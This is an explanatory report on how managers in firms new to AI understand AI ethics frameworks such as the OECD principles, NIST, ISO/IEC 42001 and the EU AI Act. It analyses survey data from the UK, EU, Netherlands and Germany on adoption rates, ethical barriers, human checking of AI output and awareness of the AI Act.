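# How managers in firms new to AI understand AI ethics, and whether it affects what they deploy

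## What "AI ethics" and "early in AI adoption" mean for a business

AI ethics is the question of which uses of artificial intelligence are right or acceptable. The term also covers the principles that governments, companies and scholars have proposed in response, such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. In a business, the question usually comes up in ordinary work, such as when a letting agent pastes a tenant's complaint into ChatGPT to draft a reply, or a manager asks it to rank forty job applications. The firm may or may not decide whether such uses are acceptable, who checks the results, and whether the tenant or applicants should know. Businesses usually call the policies, roles and checks that deal with these decisions "responsible AI".

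An early-stage firm is planning or piloting AI, or uses it for only a few tasks, usually with ready-made tools. Most firms that use AI fit this description, although survey estimates of how many firms use it at all vary widely.

### The frameworks a manager might meet

Published guidance on AI ethics comes in several forms, which differ mainly in who issues them and what happens to a firm that ignores them.

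The most general AI ethics guidelines are principles agreed between governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the five principles, AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human rights (including fairness and privacy), be transparent, and be robust and secure, and someone should be accountable for it. Nobody enforces the principles against individual firms. They affect firms mostly through the national policies that draw on them.

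Australia's federal government published eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles in 2019, which overlap heavily with the OECD's. One addition is contestability, the principle that people significantly affected by an AI system should have a timely way to challenge its use or output.

Neither list gives a firm much guidance on what to do. A risk management framework gives more, because it lists activities. The best known is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, released in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) summarises its four parts. "Map" means learning about an AI system's risks and opportunities, "measure" means assessing those risks, "manage" means acting to reduce them, and "govern" means organising this work across the firm.

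ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. To meet it, a firm writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify this management system, but the certificate does not show that any particular AI tool is fair or accurate.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and it can reach firms outside the EU that sell AI systems there. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and attaches detailed duties to "high-risk" ones, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For chatbots and some AI-generated content it mainly requires disclosure. The text of 2024 phases these rules in:

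- February 2025: the bans, and a duty on firms to see that staff who work with AI know enough about it
- August 2025: rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT
- August 2026: most other provisions, including the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment
- August 2027: duties for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the two dates when the high-risk rules take effect, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Many guides for small firms still give the dates set in 2024, so a manager considering a high-risk use should check the current consolidated text of the Act.

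### Firms that build AI and firms that buy it

The AI Act separates "providers", which develop an AI system or commission one and market it under their own name, from "deployers", which use a system in their work. For a high-risk system, the provider has most of the obligations: risk management, data quality, technical documentation and an assessment before sale. The deployer has to follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the system and keep the logs. A deployer can unintentionally become a provider, for instance by putting its own brand on a high-risk system.

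Nearly all firms new to AI deploy it rather than develop it. In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's (DSIT) *UK Business Data Survey 2026* found that only 6% of AI-using firms used data to develop, train or improve AI or automated decision systems. The Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that free software and purchased external software were the most common routes to AI across industries. Only 5% of AI-using firms told DSIT that they had tools that make decisions without human involvement. DSIT notes that some firms may have read these questions narrowly, but the typical case is still a person using a chatbot rather than a bank with its own lending model.

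Much of the detailed guidance is a poor fit for a manager whose firm subscribes to an AI tool. Dotan and colleagues turned the NIST framework into a questionnaire with three life-cycle stages: planning and design, data collection and model building, and deployment. Only deployment describes anything such a firm does. The firm cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, but it can choose its supplier, restrict what staff type in, check the output, tell customers it uses the tool, or stop using it.

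Small firms face a separate difficulty because most existing models of good AI ethics practice come from private companies, especially big technology and consulting firms, as Dotan and colleagues point out. These models reflect how such companies work. Microsoft's model, for example, places senior management's support at the last stage, whereas in a small firm the founder is usually the one who first raised the matter. Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises*, similarly criticise models of AI adoption in general, which tend to assume specialist teams, formal governance and steady funding. The criticism applies less to the broad principles, since the OECD's are addressed to everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle and ISO/IEC 42001 covers organisations that only use AI. Even so, a small firm that buys AI and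 accepts all these principles can still find few worked instructions for its own situation.

### How many firms use AI

Published estimates of the share of firms using AI in 2025 and 2026 range from 16% to 69%. The lowest comes from DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, which was based on 3,500 telephone interviews. The second wave, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), covered 3,503 firms. The share had doubled to 32%, according to Ingham (2026) in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. The highest estimate comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries.

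| Survey | Firms it covers | Respondent and date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, adoption survey, first wave | UK private firms with five or more staff, with health, education and public administration outside its scope | Person responsible for technology, February to May 2025 | 16% |
| Same survey, second wave (Ingham) | UK firms with five or more staff | Telephone interview, January to April 2026 | 32% |
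| ONS | UK firms with ten or more staff | Business survey, June 2026 | About 35% |
| DSIT, Business Data Survey | UK businesses of any size that handle digitised data, including sole traders | Most senior person responsible for data, October 2025 to January 2026 | 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | US, UK, German and Australian firms | Mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |

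Adoption estimates differ partly because adoption has grown. The ONS put it at around 12% in September 2023, so a figure from early 2025 was bound to look low by mid-2026.

The base, the group from which a survey calculates its percentage, explains more of the difference. The 41% figure excludes firms that handle no digitised data. Firms that do handle it make up 86% of UK businesses, so if the rest use no AI, about 35% of all businesses use it (0.41 × 0.86). The ONS headline figure is also about 35%, but it describes a different population because it excludes firms with fewer than ten staff. ONS found that 28% of those smaller firms use AI, compared with 49% of firms with 250 or more staff.

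The wording of survey questions also affects which businesses count as adopters. According to the questionnaire in the technical report for DSIT's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), interviewers named ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, said that free tools counted, and read out a list of purposes. The most common of these was looking up information in place of a search engine. An owner who asks ChatGPT about VAT rules is an adopter on this definition, but might well say no if asked whether the business uses "AI technologies".

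Adoption figures also depend on who answers the survey. For the 16% figure, interviewers spoke to the person in charge of technology, and DSIT warns that this cannot detect "shadow" adoption, where staff use AI without the firm's knowledge. Such use may be common. ONS found that 55% of workers use AI, though that figure includes the self-employed and counts use for education as well as work. Shadow adoption matters for ethics because a firm that does not know it uses AI has little reason to write rules about it.

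Executives, by contrast, seem to count their firms' AI use generously. ONS quotes a UK figure of 71% from the executive survey, about double its own estimate. It attributes such gaps partly to executives' top-down view of the whole firm and partly to the size of the firms in each sample. Yotzov and colleagues note that adoption estimates in recent studies differ by more than a factor of ten. Much of the use behind their own adoption figure of 69% must be light, because the executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and about nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms.

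Depth of use is a better guide than adoption to whether a firm is at an early stage. Among AI-using firms with ten or more staff, only 10% told ONS that they used it extensively. The average number of AI technologies per adopter rose only from about 1.4 in 2023 to about 1.6 in 2026, while the number of adopters nearly tripled. DSIT found in 2025 that 53% of adopters used AI "constantly", which is probably consistent with these figures because a firm can use one chatbot all day for one kind of task.

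How a survey defines AI use affects any statistic about "firms using AI". A loose definition includes sole traders with a free AI account, few of whom have written an AI policy, so it lowers the share of AI users with a policy. Two surveys with different definitions can therefore report different shares even if no firm has changed its conduct.

### Two maturity scales

AI maturity is how widely, regularly and skilfully an organisation uses AI. Responsible AI maturity is how developed its policies, roles and checks for acceptable use are. A marketing agency that runs all its copy through a chatbot without reviewing the output could have fairly high AI maturity but no responsible AI maturity.

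Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich propose a model of AI maturity for small and medium-sized firms. It has five levels: discovery, experimentation, implementation, deployment and optimisation. These stand for increasing learning and integration, and a firm may stop at a middle level, slip back, or be further along in one respect than in another. Since two firms at the same level can look quite unlike each other, the model adds four typical patterns:

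- Emerging explorers try things out piecemeal, mostly because the owner is interested.
- Broad implementers use vendors' standard tools across many activities but build up little skill of their own.
- Focused specialists integrate AI deeply into one or two areas that matter to the business.
- Advanced leaders coordinate their own skills with outside help and use AI in strategic decisions as well as routine work.

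Most early-stage firms would presumably count as explorers or, if they have bought several tools, as broad implementers. Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich's model is conceptual; they have not tested it on firms, and they give no thresholds between its levels.

For responsible AI maturity, Dotan and colleagues offer something closer to a scoring sheet. Their questionnaire has 60 statements under nine topics, each about a concrete action, such as whether the firm regularly evaluates and documents bias. An evaluator rates each statement low, medium or high on three measures. Coverage is how much of the relevant NIST guidance the firm's activity takes in. Robustness is how regular, systematic and well resourced the activity is. Input diversity is how wide a range of people the firm consults. With one point for low, two for medium and three for high, the total converts to a score:

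| Points | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A twelve-person recruitment agency might look into bias in its CV-screening tool only when a client complains, cover some of the other risks, and ask nobody outside the firm. It would rate medium on coverage and low on the other two measures, giving it four points and a score of 2.

The robustness measure draws on four tiers that NIST uses for privacy and cybersecurity. At the "partial" tier, a firm reacts to problems ad hoc. At the "risk informed" tier, it assesses risks, but informally and irregularly. At the "repeatable" tier, it has systematic practices or company-wide policies, and at the "adaptive" tier, it reviews and revises them as circumstances change. The recruitment agency is at the "partial" tier.

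A small firm may progress along this scale by measuring and managing risks first and writing policies later, the reverse of what Dotan and colleagues expect in a large corporation. One startup they consulted worried that evaluators would overlook its real work on ethics because none of it was in a company-wide document. A firm that scores high on governance and low on everything else may be ethics washing, which means having policies that nobody carries out. The scores depend heavily on the evaluator's judgement, and Dotan and colleagues expect them to vary a good deal between evaluators.

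In practice the two scales overlap. Risk governance and responsible AI is one of the eight dimensions of AI maturity in Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich's model, and the AI maturity models of IBM and the consultancy PwC also include ethics. If a researcher using such a model finds that mature firms are more ethical, that is partly because ethics counts toward the maturity score. To learn whether experience with AI improves conduct, the researcher has to measure use and safeguards separately.

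### Awareness, understanding, commitment and practice

A manager may have heard of the EU AI Act without knowing what it requires, know what it requires without having adopted any rule, or have a rule that nobody follows. Surveys often report all of these under one heading such as "AI governance". Each needs a question of its own:

| What to measure | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Before this interview, had you heard of the EU AI Act? |
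| Understanding | Your firm uses a supplier's software to rank job applicants. Does the Act put duties on the supplier, on your firm, or on both? |
| Commitment | Does your firm have a policy on AI, either written or informal? |
| Practice | Think of the last ten texts that AI drafted for your firm. How many did someone check before they went out? |

DSIT came close to measuring the first two with a single question in the Business Data Survey. Respondents could say that they were aware of AI regulatory guidance and understood it, that they had heard of it but weren't sure what it involved, or that they weren't aware of it. This is better than a yes/no question, but respondents rated their own understanding. Only 58% of the firms that said they understood the guidance also agreed that it was clear and easy to understand, which gives some reason to doubt those ratings. The question also doesn't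 name a document, so one respondent may have been thinking of the AI Act and another of a trade association leaflet. Interviewers didn't ask the question of firms that were still planning to adopt AI, which have the most decisions ahead of them.

The commitment question in the same survey distinguishes a formal written policy from informal guidance, which is useful in small firms where the owner's instructions serve as the policy. A yes is still little evidence about ethics, because a rule against pasting client files into a chatbot counts even if the firm has never considered fairness.

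Practice is the hardest to measure. In its 2025 adoption survey, DSIT asked firms using AI how much human input or checking they applied to AI output, but the answers came by telephone from the person responsible for each firm's technology, who has an incentive to describe the checking as thorough. Dotan and colleagues try to address this by requiring evidence with each score, such as a company document or an evaluator's first-hand knowledge of the work. They also have evaluators record whether they found no evidence or found evidence that the firm does not do what it says.

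## Representative surveys of businesses

A representative survey samples firms and weights their answers so that the results represent a whole business population, including the many firms with no interest in AI. The UK government has run two such surveys on AI adoption. In the 2025 survey it asked whether ethical concerns held firms back, and in both it asked firms using AI how much people check the output. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, also publishes figures on ethics as a reason for not using AI, but it calculates them from a very different group of firms.

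### Who answered the UK surveys

DSIT commissioned IFF Research and Technopolis Group for the 2025 survey. Interviewers took the sample from a commercial database and spoke to each firm for about 20 minutes. They began each interview by checking that the person responsible for technology knew the firm's technology well.

The survey deliberately included extra firms in sectors likely to use AI, such as finance and information and communication, and far more large firms than a proportional sample would contain. Weighting corrects for this by counting the 318 large firms (250 or more staff) as 62 and the 1,402 micro firms (five to nine staff) as 1,794. Because of this sampling, 700 of the 3,500 firms interviewed (20%) used AI, while the published, weighted adoption rate is 16%. After weighting, firms with fewer than 50 staff make up about 91% of the total, so an overall percentage from this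 survey mostly describes small firms.

Interviewers called 38,983 businesses, and the response rate was 9%. A rate that low could distort the results if firms keen on AI were more willing to talk. This is less worrying because only 7% of the businesses called refused, while interviewers never reached anyone directly at 54%. It also helps that DSIT rewrote the introduction to talk about advances in technology generally, after some firms without AI felt in test interviews that the subject wasn't relevant to them. Weighting by size and sector still can't correct for firms that are hard to reach for other reasons, such as having nobody who deals with technology.

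The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the second survey, also carried out by telephone, in October 2026.

These interviews cannot detect shadow adoption, which affects the figures on checking as well as those on adoption. If a firm's only AI use is hidden, interviewers record the firm as a non-user and don't ask how it checks the output. In a firm counted as a user, the respondent can describe only the tools they know about. Staff probably check less when they use a tool privately than when a manager has approved it, so both gaps are likely to make checking look more common than it is.

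The choice of respondent may also affect the answers about ethics. A head of IT is well placed to say what software the firm has, but an HR manager is more likely to have dealt with a rejected applicant's complaint. In a firm of six people, one person may do both jobs.

### How large a barrier ethics is

DSIT asked every firm which factors prevented it from adopting AI or, if it already used AI, which had held it back in the past. Firms could name several factors, and then rated the significance of each. DSIT's report calls ethical concerns "the barrier seen as most significant" because 80% of the firms that named them rated them somewhat or very significant.

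Only 22% of firms named them, however. The 22% is a share of all firms and the 80% is a share of that 22%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all firms that regarded ethics as a significant barrier: 0.22 × 0.80 = 0.176, or about 18%. The same calculation for every barrier puts them on a common base:

| Barrier | Named it (% of all firms) | Rated it significant (% of those naming it) | Named it and rated it significant (% of all firms) |
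|---|---|---|---|
| No use for AI identified | 71 | 62 | 44 |
| Limited AI skills or knowledge | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| Lack of tools or platforms for developing models | 48 | 64 | 31 |
| Too complex to integrate and scale | 29 | 70 | 20 |
| Unclear or uncertain regulation | 28 | 72 | 20 |
| Ethical concerns | 22 | 80 | 18 |
| High cost | 23 | 76 | 17 |
| Data too complex | 21 | 70 | 15 |
| Locked in to one vendor | 7 | 60 | 4 |

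On this base, ethics falls from first to sixth among the barriers. Compared with ethics, two and a half times as many firms report having found no use for AI as a significant barrier, and twice as many report a lack of skills.

The products are approximate because DSIT rounds its percentages. Allowing for rounding, the ethics figure could be from 17.1% to 18.1% and the cost figure from 17.0% to 18.0%, so either could be the larger. Several figures in the middle column could also be off by a point because they are sums of DSIT's separately rounded "somewhat" and "very" significant shares. The 22% also has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points either way. It is safest to treat integration, regulation, ethics and cost as about equal, well behind the top three.

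Ethics is probably rated so highly because firms rated only the barriers they had named. Almost any firm can say it has limited AI skills, and many that did thought this unimportant. A manager who brings up ethics is more likely to care about it. Cost and regulation, which fewer than 30% of firms named, were also rated highly, although vendor lock-in was not. Ethics also leads only narrowly, and if only "very significant" ratings count, cost is ahead by 46% to 45%.

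DSIT slightly overstates its findings when it writes in its summary that firms citing ethical concerns considered these the most significant barrier. Supporting that claim would require each firm to rank its barriers, but DSIT collected a separate rating for each one. A firm could therefore rate ethics, cost and regulation all "very significant", and the report does not show how many did.

A "significant" rating also does not establish that ethics keeps a firm from using AI. Even the 51% of all firms that did not see AI as relevant to them could name ethical concerns. If such concerns were equally common among firms with and without a use for AI, about 16 of the 22 firms in every hundred that named ethics would have found no use for it anyway, and removing their ethical worries would not make them users. Others among the 22% already use AI and were recalling an earlier hesitation that they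 had evidently overcome.

Ethical concerns seem to matter a good deal to about one in six UK firms, and to be the deciding factor for an unknown but probably smaller share.

### Ethical concerns after adoption

Ethical concerns seem to persist after firms start using AI. DSIT asked the 700 users what was hindering, or had hindered, wider use across the organisation, and 24% named ethical concerns. A similar share of all firms, 22%, named them as a barrier to adopting AI, but the two questions differ too much for the small gap to be meaningful.

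Ethics was again some way down the list of barriers. Users most often named limited skills (54%), a lack of tools for developing models (37%) and not having identified a use (30%). Complexity, regulation and cost were each at 25% or 26%, while 21% said nothing was hindering them. DSIT did not publish significance ratings for these answers, so the calculation above can't be applied to them.

Among users, 32% of mid-sized firms (50 to 249 staff) and 34% of large firms named ethics, compared with 24% overall. Mid-sized and large firms carry little weight in the overall figure, so the share among users with fewer than 50 staff must be about 23%.

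It would be easy to conclude that bigger firms take ethics more seriously, but they report more of most obstacles:

| What hinders wider use | All AI users | Large AI users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cost | 25% | 43% | 18 points |
| Data too complex | 23% | 39% | 16 points |
| Unclear regulation | 26% | 39% | 13 points |
| Ethical concerns | 24% | 34% | 10 points |

Ethics shows the smallest rise of the four. A large firm has more systems to connect, more customer data and usually a legal department, so it may run into more problems of every kind when it tries to extend a tool from one team to forty. The figures by firm size are also rough. Judging by the adoption rates for each size, DSIT interviewed about 140 mid-sized and 115 large users, so each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points.

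### How many firms check what AI produces

The same 700 firms told DSIT how much human input or checking they applied to AI's outputs or decisions:

| Human input or checking, 2025 | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Significant | 67% |
| Some | 17% |
| A little | 10% |
| None | 2% |
| It varies | 1% |
| Don't know | 3% |

DSIT's headline figure of 84% with "at least some" checking combines the top two rows. Adding firms that check a little brings it to 94%.

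Most of these answers come from firms new to AI. Among firms using AI for text, by far the most common kind, 60% had started within the past year and another 15% were still piloting it. The survey therefore gives little evidence that firms new to AI typically let it run unsupervised, though its answers come from the people in charge of technology.

It is unclear how reassuring this result is. "Significant" checking could mean verifying every figure in a tender or reading through a blog post before publishing it. DSIT's report prints the wording of a different question under these results, so readers cannot see exactly what interviewers asked. Respondents may also have shown social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself or one's firm look good.

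Each firm also gives a single answer for all its uses of AI. Among firms using AI or planning to, 72% named marketing as an area of use and 26% named HR. A firm could truthfully report significant checking if it edits its AI-written adverts line by line but accepts an AI ranking of CVs without checking it.

In October 2026 the European Commission published a similar-looking figure that measures something else, from a Eurobarometer survey of small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" firms (somewhat larger than medium-sized). The survey covered AI together with "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps managers allocate work, set schedules or assess staff. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of the firms used such tools, mostly in a limited and experimental way, and only 2% fully automated decisions. Of the users,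 36% monitored performance and productivity with them. A person may make the final decision in nearly all these firms, but a supervisor could still approve the software's suggested ratings with little checking.

### Whether checking fell in 2026

In the second UK survey, 81% of AI users reported at least some human input or checking, three percentage points fewer than in 2025. The figure comes from *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* (Saxton, 2026), a commentary on the government report by a writer who publishes a framework of AI controls for businesses. Saxton treats the change as a real decline in the share of adopters who checked the output, in the year that adoption doubled.

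Whether three points is more than chance depends on how many AI users each survey reached. The 2025 base is 700. Saxton gives no base for 2026, but 32% of 3,503 firms is about 1,120. With those numbers, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 700 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 1,120) ≈ 0.018

and the 95% margin is about twice that, or 3.6 points. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of 6.6 points to a rise of 0.6.

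That margin is probably too small, because weighting makes a survey less precise than an unweighted one with the same number of interviews. Judging by the size and sector weights in the 2025 survey, the variance is around 1.3 times as large, which would widen the margin to about four points. The second survey may also have included extra AI users, as the first did, which would narrow the margin. With 1,400 of them, it would be 3.4 points before allowing for weighting. A three-point fall fails the usual significance test under all of these assumptions. Differences in how the two surveys were carried out, such as a change of contractor or question order, would add error that the formula leaves out.

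A small real fall in the share of AI users checking output is still quite possible, even if no firm became more careless. The share of firms using AI doubled, so if few earlier users gave it up, about half of the users in 2026 were new. If 84% of the earlier users still checked output, a rate of 78% among the new users would produce the overall 81%. That would be consistent with later adopters being less cautious than earlier ones. The published totals can't distinguish this from a slight decline among all users, or from no change.

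The number of firms using AI with little or no reported checking very likely doubled between 2025 and 2026, whether or not the rate of checking among users changed. In 2025, 16% of firms used AI and 16% of those did not report at least some checking, which comes to 2.6% of all firms. In 2026, the figures were 32% and 19%, which comes to 6.1%. (Both totals include firms that checked a little, said it varied or did not know.) Most of the increase came from wider adoption, since the 2026 total would have been 5.1% even if the rate of checking had stayed at 84%.

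Medium-sized firms reported less checking than large firms in both years. In 2025, 77% of them reported at least some checking, compared with 87% of both micro and large firms. In 2026, according to Saxton, 8% of medium-sized users did no checking at all, compared with under 1% of large ones. If the survey reached around 200 medium-sized users, the 8% could easily be four points too high or too low, but seeing the same pattern in both years makes it more believable than either figure would be alone.

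Saxton guesses that at this size several teams are using AI before anyone has the authority to oversee it. That seems plausible, since in a firm of seven the person who answers the phone may well also read the AI's output, and a firm of a thousand is more likely to have an oversight procedure. The surveys did not test this explanation, though. It also suggests that guidance aimed at "small and medium-sized enterprises" may group together firms with different needs, because on this measure micro firms look much more like large ones.

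A check also depends on whether the person doing it can spot a mistake. In June 2026, only 11% of UK firms with ten or more staff told ONS that more than half of their workforce had received AI-related training. That percentage appears to include firms that don't use AI, and a firm where two people use a chatbot doesn't need to train everyone, so it doesn't show that checkers are untrained. It does make it unlikely that most of the reported checking is done by people with formal training.

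### Eurostat's figures on ethics

EU figures on ethics as a barrier look much lower than the British ones. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reports from Eurostat's 2025 data that 3.45% of medium-sized and 3.36% of large enterprises cited ethical considerations as a reason for not using AI. Markeviciute concludes that only 3.36% of large companies are concerned about ethics.

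That conclusion doesn't follow, because most of the companies in the calculation were never asked for their reasons. Eurostat asks only enterprises that do not use AI but have considered it. The AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, puts this group at 11.1% of EU enterprises with ten or more staff in 2025. Eurostat publishes the results both as a share of that group and as a share of all enterprises. For example, lack of expertise was cited by 70.31% of the group, but 7.76% of all enterprises.

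Markeviciute's percentages fit the second base, all firms. They can be converted to the first, firms that had considered AI, using AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026), which gives the expertise barrier by size for that group. Among medium-sized firms, 69.2% of those that had considered AI reported this barrier, compared with Markeviciute's 10.51% of all firms. The group that had considered AI must therefore be 10.51 / 69.2, or about 15%, of medium-sized firms, so 3.45% of all medium-sized firms is about 23% of that group. The same calculation for large firms, using 10.32% and 65.1%, gives 21% of those that had considered AI.

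| EU enterprises, 2025 | Medium (50–249 staff) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 30% | 55% |
| Considered AI but do not use it (calculated) | 15% | 16% |
| Never considered it (remainder) | 54% | 29% |
| Cite ethics, as a share of all enterprises | 3.45% | 3.36% |
| Cite ethics, as a share of those that considered AI (calculated) | about 23% | about 21% |

Eurostat has not published the calculated rows in this form, but other answers support the method. Converting Markeviciute's figure for privacy concerns among medium-sized firms gives 52%, close to the 52.72% that the AI Council at BCCI reports for firms of all sizes. Markeviciute gives no ethics figure for firms with 10 to 49 staff, the group where AI is least common and early-stage firms are most likely to fall.

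The converted figures and DSIT's 22% describe different groups of firms, so although they are almost the same, they don't show that about a fifth of firms everywhere have ethical objections. DSIT's figure covers all firms, including users and firms that had never thought about AI, while Eurostat's covers only firms that had looked at AI and were not using it. The Eurostat group is closer to what most people would want to know about, since its members had an actual decision to explain. Firms in that group could give several reasons, and ethics was rarely the only one; about 70% cited a lack of expertise.

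The options on the two lists also differ, which may matter as much as the base. Eurostat has separate options for ethical considerations, for privacy and data protection, and for unclear legal consequences. DSIT's list of barriers had regulation and ethics but nothing on privacy. A British manager worried about putting client files into ChatGPT had to choose "ethical concerns", "regulation is unclear" or nothing, unless they raised privacy unprompted. Some of DSIT's 22% were therefore probably thinking about data protection.

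When surveys list privacy as a separate answer, firms choose it much more often than ethics. Among EU enterprises that had considered AI, 53% cited privacy and data protection, up from 49% in 2024, and 54% cited unclear legal consequences. In a commercial poll, YouGov found a similar gap among businesses with no plans to use AI, with 49% citing data privacy and security and 19% citing ethical concerns.

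ONS has asked UK firms about barriers in yet another way. In June 2026, 41% of firms with ten or more staff said nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months, whereas only 3% in DSIT's survey said nothing was hindering them. A firm that has never considered using AI can truthfully tell ONS that nothing delayed its adoption and tell DSIT that it has found no use for AI. ONS describes employee concerns and regulatory issues as less common barriers than cost and lack of expertise, and its article gives no figure for ethics.

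If privacy counts as an ethical consideration, as it does in standard AI ethics principles, then ethical considerations put off at least half of the EU firms that considered AI and are not using it. But only about a fifth of the medium-sized and large firms among them chose the answer labelled "ethical". Managers seem to treat data protection as a legal or security matter and to use the word "ethics" for other concerns.

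## Surveys asking managers which frameworks they know and which policies they have

Representative surveys have mostly asked firms what holds them back from using AI and how they check its output. Measuring what managers know requires asking about a specific principle, law or standard by name. The most detailed survey that does this covers people who build AI. Surveys of ordinary firms have asked about the EU AI Act, and polls of executives ask whether their firm has an AI policy.

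### What people in AI development know

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. They recruited two-thirds through Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys, and the rest through forums such as Reddit and Kaggle. Prolific respondents had to know common programming languages, use AI tools at least weekly and work in a software-related industry. Among all respondents, 307 had developed AI professionally and 107 had not.

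Respondents rated their familiarity with nine principles and eight "governance initiatives", such as the AI Act and the NIST framework:

| At least "somewhat familiar" with | Have developed AI | Have not |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection and privacy (best-known principle) | 92% | 81% |
| Democracy and the rule of law (least-known principle) | 76% | 58% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | about 60% | about 24% |

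The last row is approximate. Among people who had developed AI, familiarity varied little across the initiatives, from about 58% to 62%. Familiarity with the NIST framework was 35.9 percentage points lower among people who had not developed AI.

Familiarity with principles is weak evidence that a manager has read any guidance, because almost anyone can claim to be somewhat familiar with an everyday word like privacy. The NIST framework is a specific document, and people without development experience fall furthest behind those with it when asked whether they know it.

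The 107 people who had not developed AI are the closest match to staff in an early-stage firm. When asked what limited their companies' involvement with AI, they most often chose privacy and security concerns (45%), ahead of lack of trust (38%) and lack of expertise (36%). But only 14 were managers, and they are a technical group, so the owner of a garage or a letting agency would presumably know less about NIST than they do.

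Among people who had developed AI, managers (including chief executives, product managers and project managers) claimed the most familiarity with every principle and every initiative. For the principles, the differences between roles could easily be chance, and role accounted for only about 3% of the variation in familiarity. For the initiatives, the differences were statistically significant even after correcting for multiple tests. In addition, 92% of managers and 85% of developers said they considered ethics principles in their work at least occasionally. Managers tended to consider human rights, non-discrimination, harm prevention and fairness, while developers' methods for reducing bias were mostly technical, such as evaluating a model's results.

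North Americans were the most familiar with every initiative except the AI Act, which Europeans knew best. Europeans were the least familiar with every principle except privacy, although this regional difference was no longer statistically significant after the correction. The difference may only mean that people who deal with detailed regulation are more modest about what they know. Familiarity with the initiatives also varied with company size, and was lowest at companies with one to five staff or more than 100.

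On a five-point scale, people with more than ten years of experience developing AI rated their familiarity with the principles only about half a point higher than those with one or two years. Experience did not predict how often they considered ethics at work, but familiarity with the initiatives did. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that this knowledge "drives ethical practice".

A single survey can't establish that. Each respondent rated their own knowledge and conduct in one sitting, so if some people tend to choose high ratings, that will produce a correlation between the two. People whose jobs already involve ethics also have more reason to learn about the AI Act. Two of the strongest predictors of familiarity with the initiatives were using Google Cloud AI and LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. This might reflect the kind of company that uses those tools,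 or respondents who tend to select many options on a survey.

Earlier research also concentrated on people who build software. In 2020 Vakkuri and colleagues published a survey of 211 software companies. According to Baldwin and colleagues, that group's work found that developers often treat AI features like any other software and that ethics guidelines have limited influence on their practice. The survey predates ChatGPT, and companies that write their own software are not typical of the firms now adopting AI.

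The research since then has similar gaps. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), which reviews about five years of studies of AI practitioners, notes that many samples overrepresented Western, white and male participants. In several studies of Asian practitioners, technically trained staff were enthusiastic about progress and played down responsible AI, often explaining that their employers put innovation ahead of ethics.

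### Awareness of the AI Act in ordinary firms

In June 2025 the Netherlands Chamber of Commerce (KVK) asked 651 entrepreneurs, from self-employed people to owners of small and medium-sized firms, about the AI Act. Half did not know the law and 7% were well informed, according to KVK's *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*. The questions were part of an online questionnaire on various topics, so respondents are less likely to have taken part because they were interested in AI.

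Three in ten of these entrepreneurs used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. Even if every well-informed entrepreneur was a user, about three-quarters of users (23 of every 30) were not well informed.

Only 2–3% were actively preparing for the Act, and more than half had no plans to. The lack of preparation is partly reasonable, since KVK explains that a small firm using ChatGPT or Copilot usually has only minor duties, mainly about transparency. But four in ten did not know whether the Act would affect them, which means many can't have made a considered decision to do nothing.

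Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, has asked firms with at least 20 staff about the AI Act in two representative telephone surveys. The first covered 602 firms in June and July 2024, just before the Act came into force. Bitkom's *Jedes vierte Unternehmen beschäftigt sich mit dem AI Act* (2024) reports that 24% had never heard of the Act. Another 24% had looked into it or were doing so, but only 3% had done so intensively.

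A year later, Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported that only 11% of 604 firms said they had not yet looked into the Act. The improvement is hard to judge because this survey instead asked firms whether the Act affected them. The 32% that answered "no" and the 30% that said they were still checking could include firms that had never read the Act.

The 2025 answers suggest that many firms had heard of the Act without understanding whom it covers. Bitkom found that 36% of firms used AI and notes that the Act requires such firms to train their staff, but only 23% of firms said the Act affected them. So at least 13% of firms, or more than a third of those using AI, did not recognise that a law already in force applied to them, although some were still checking.

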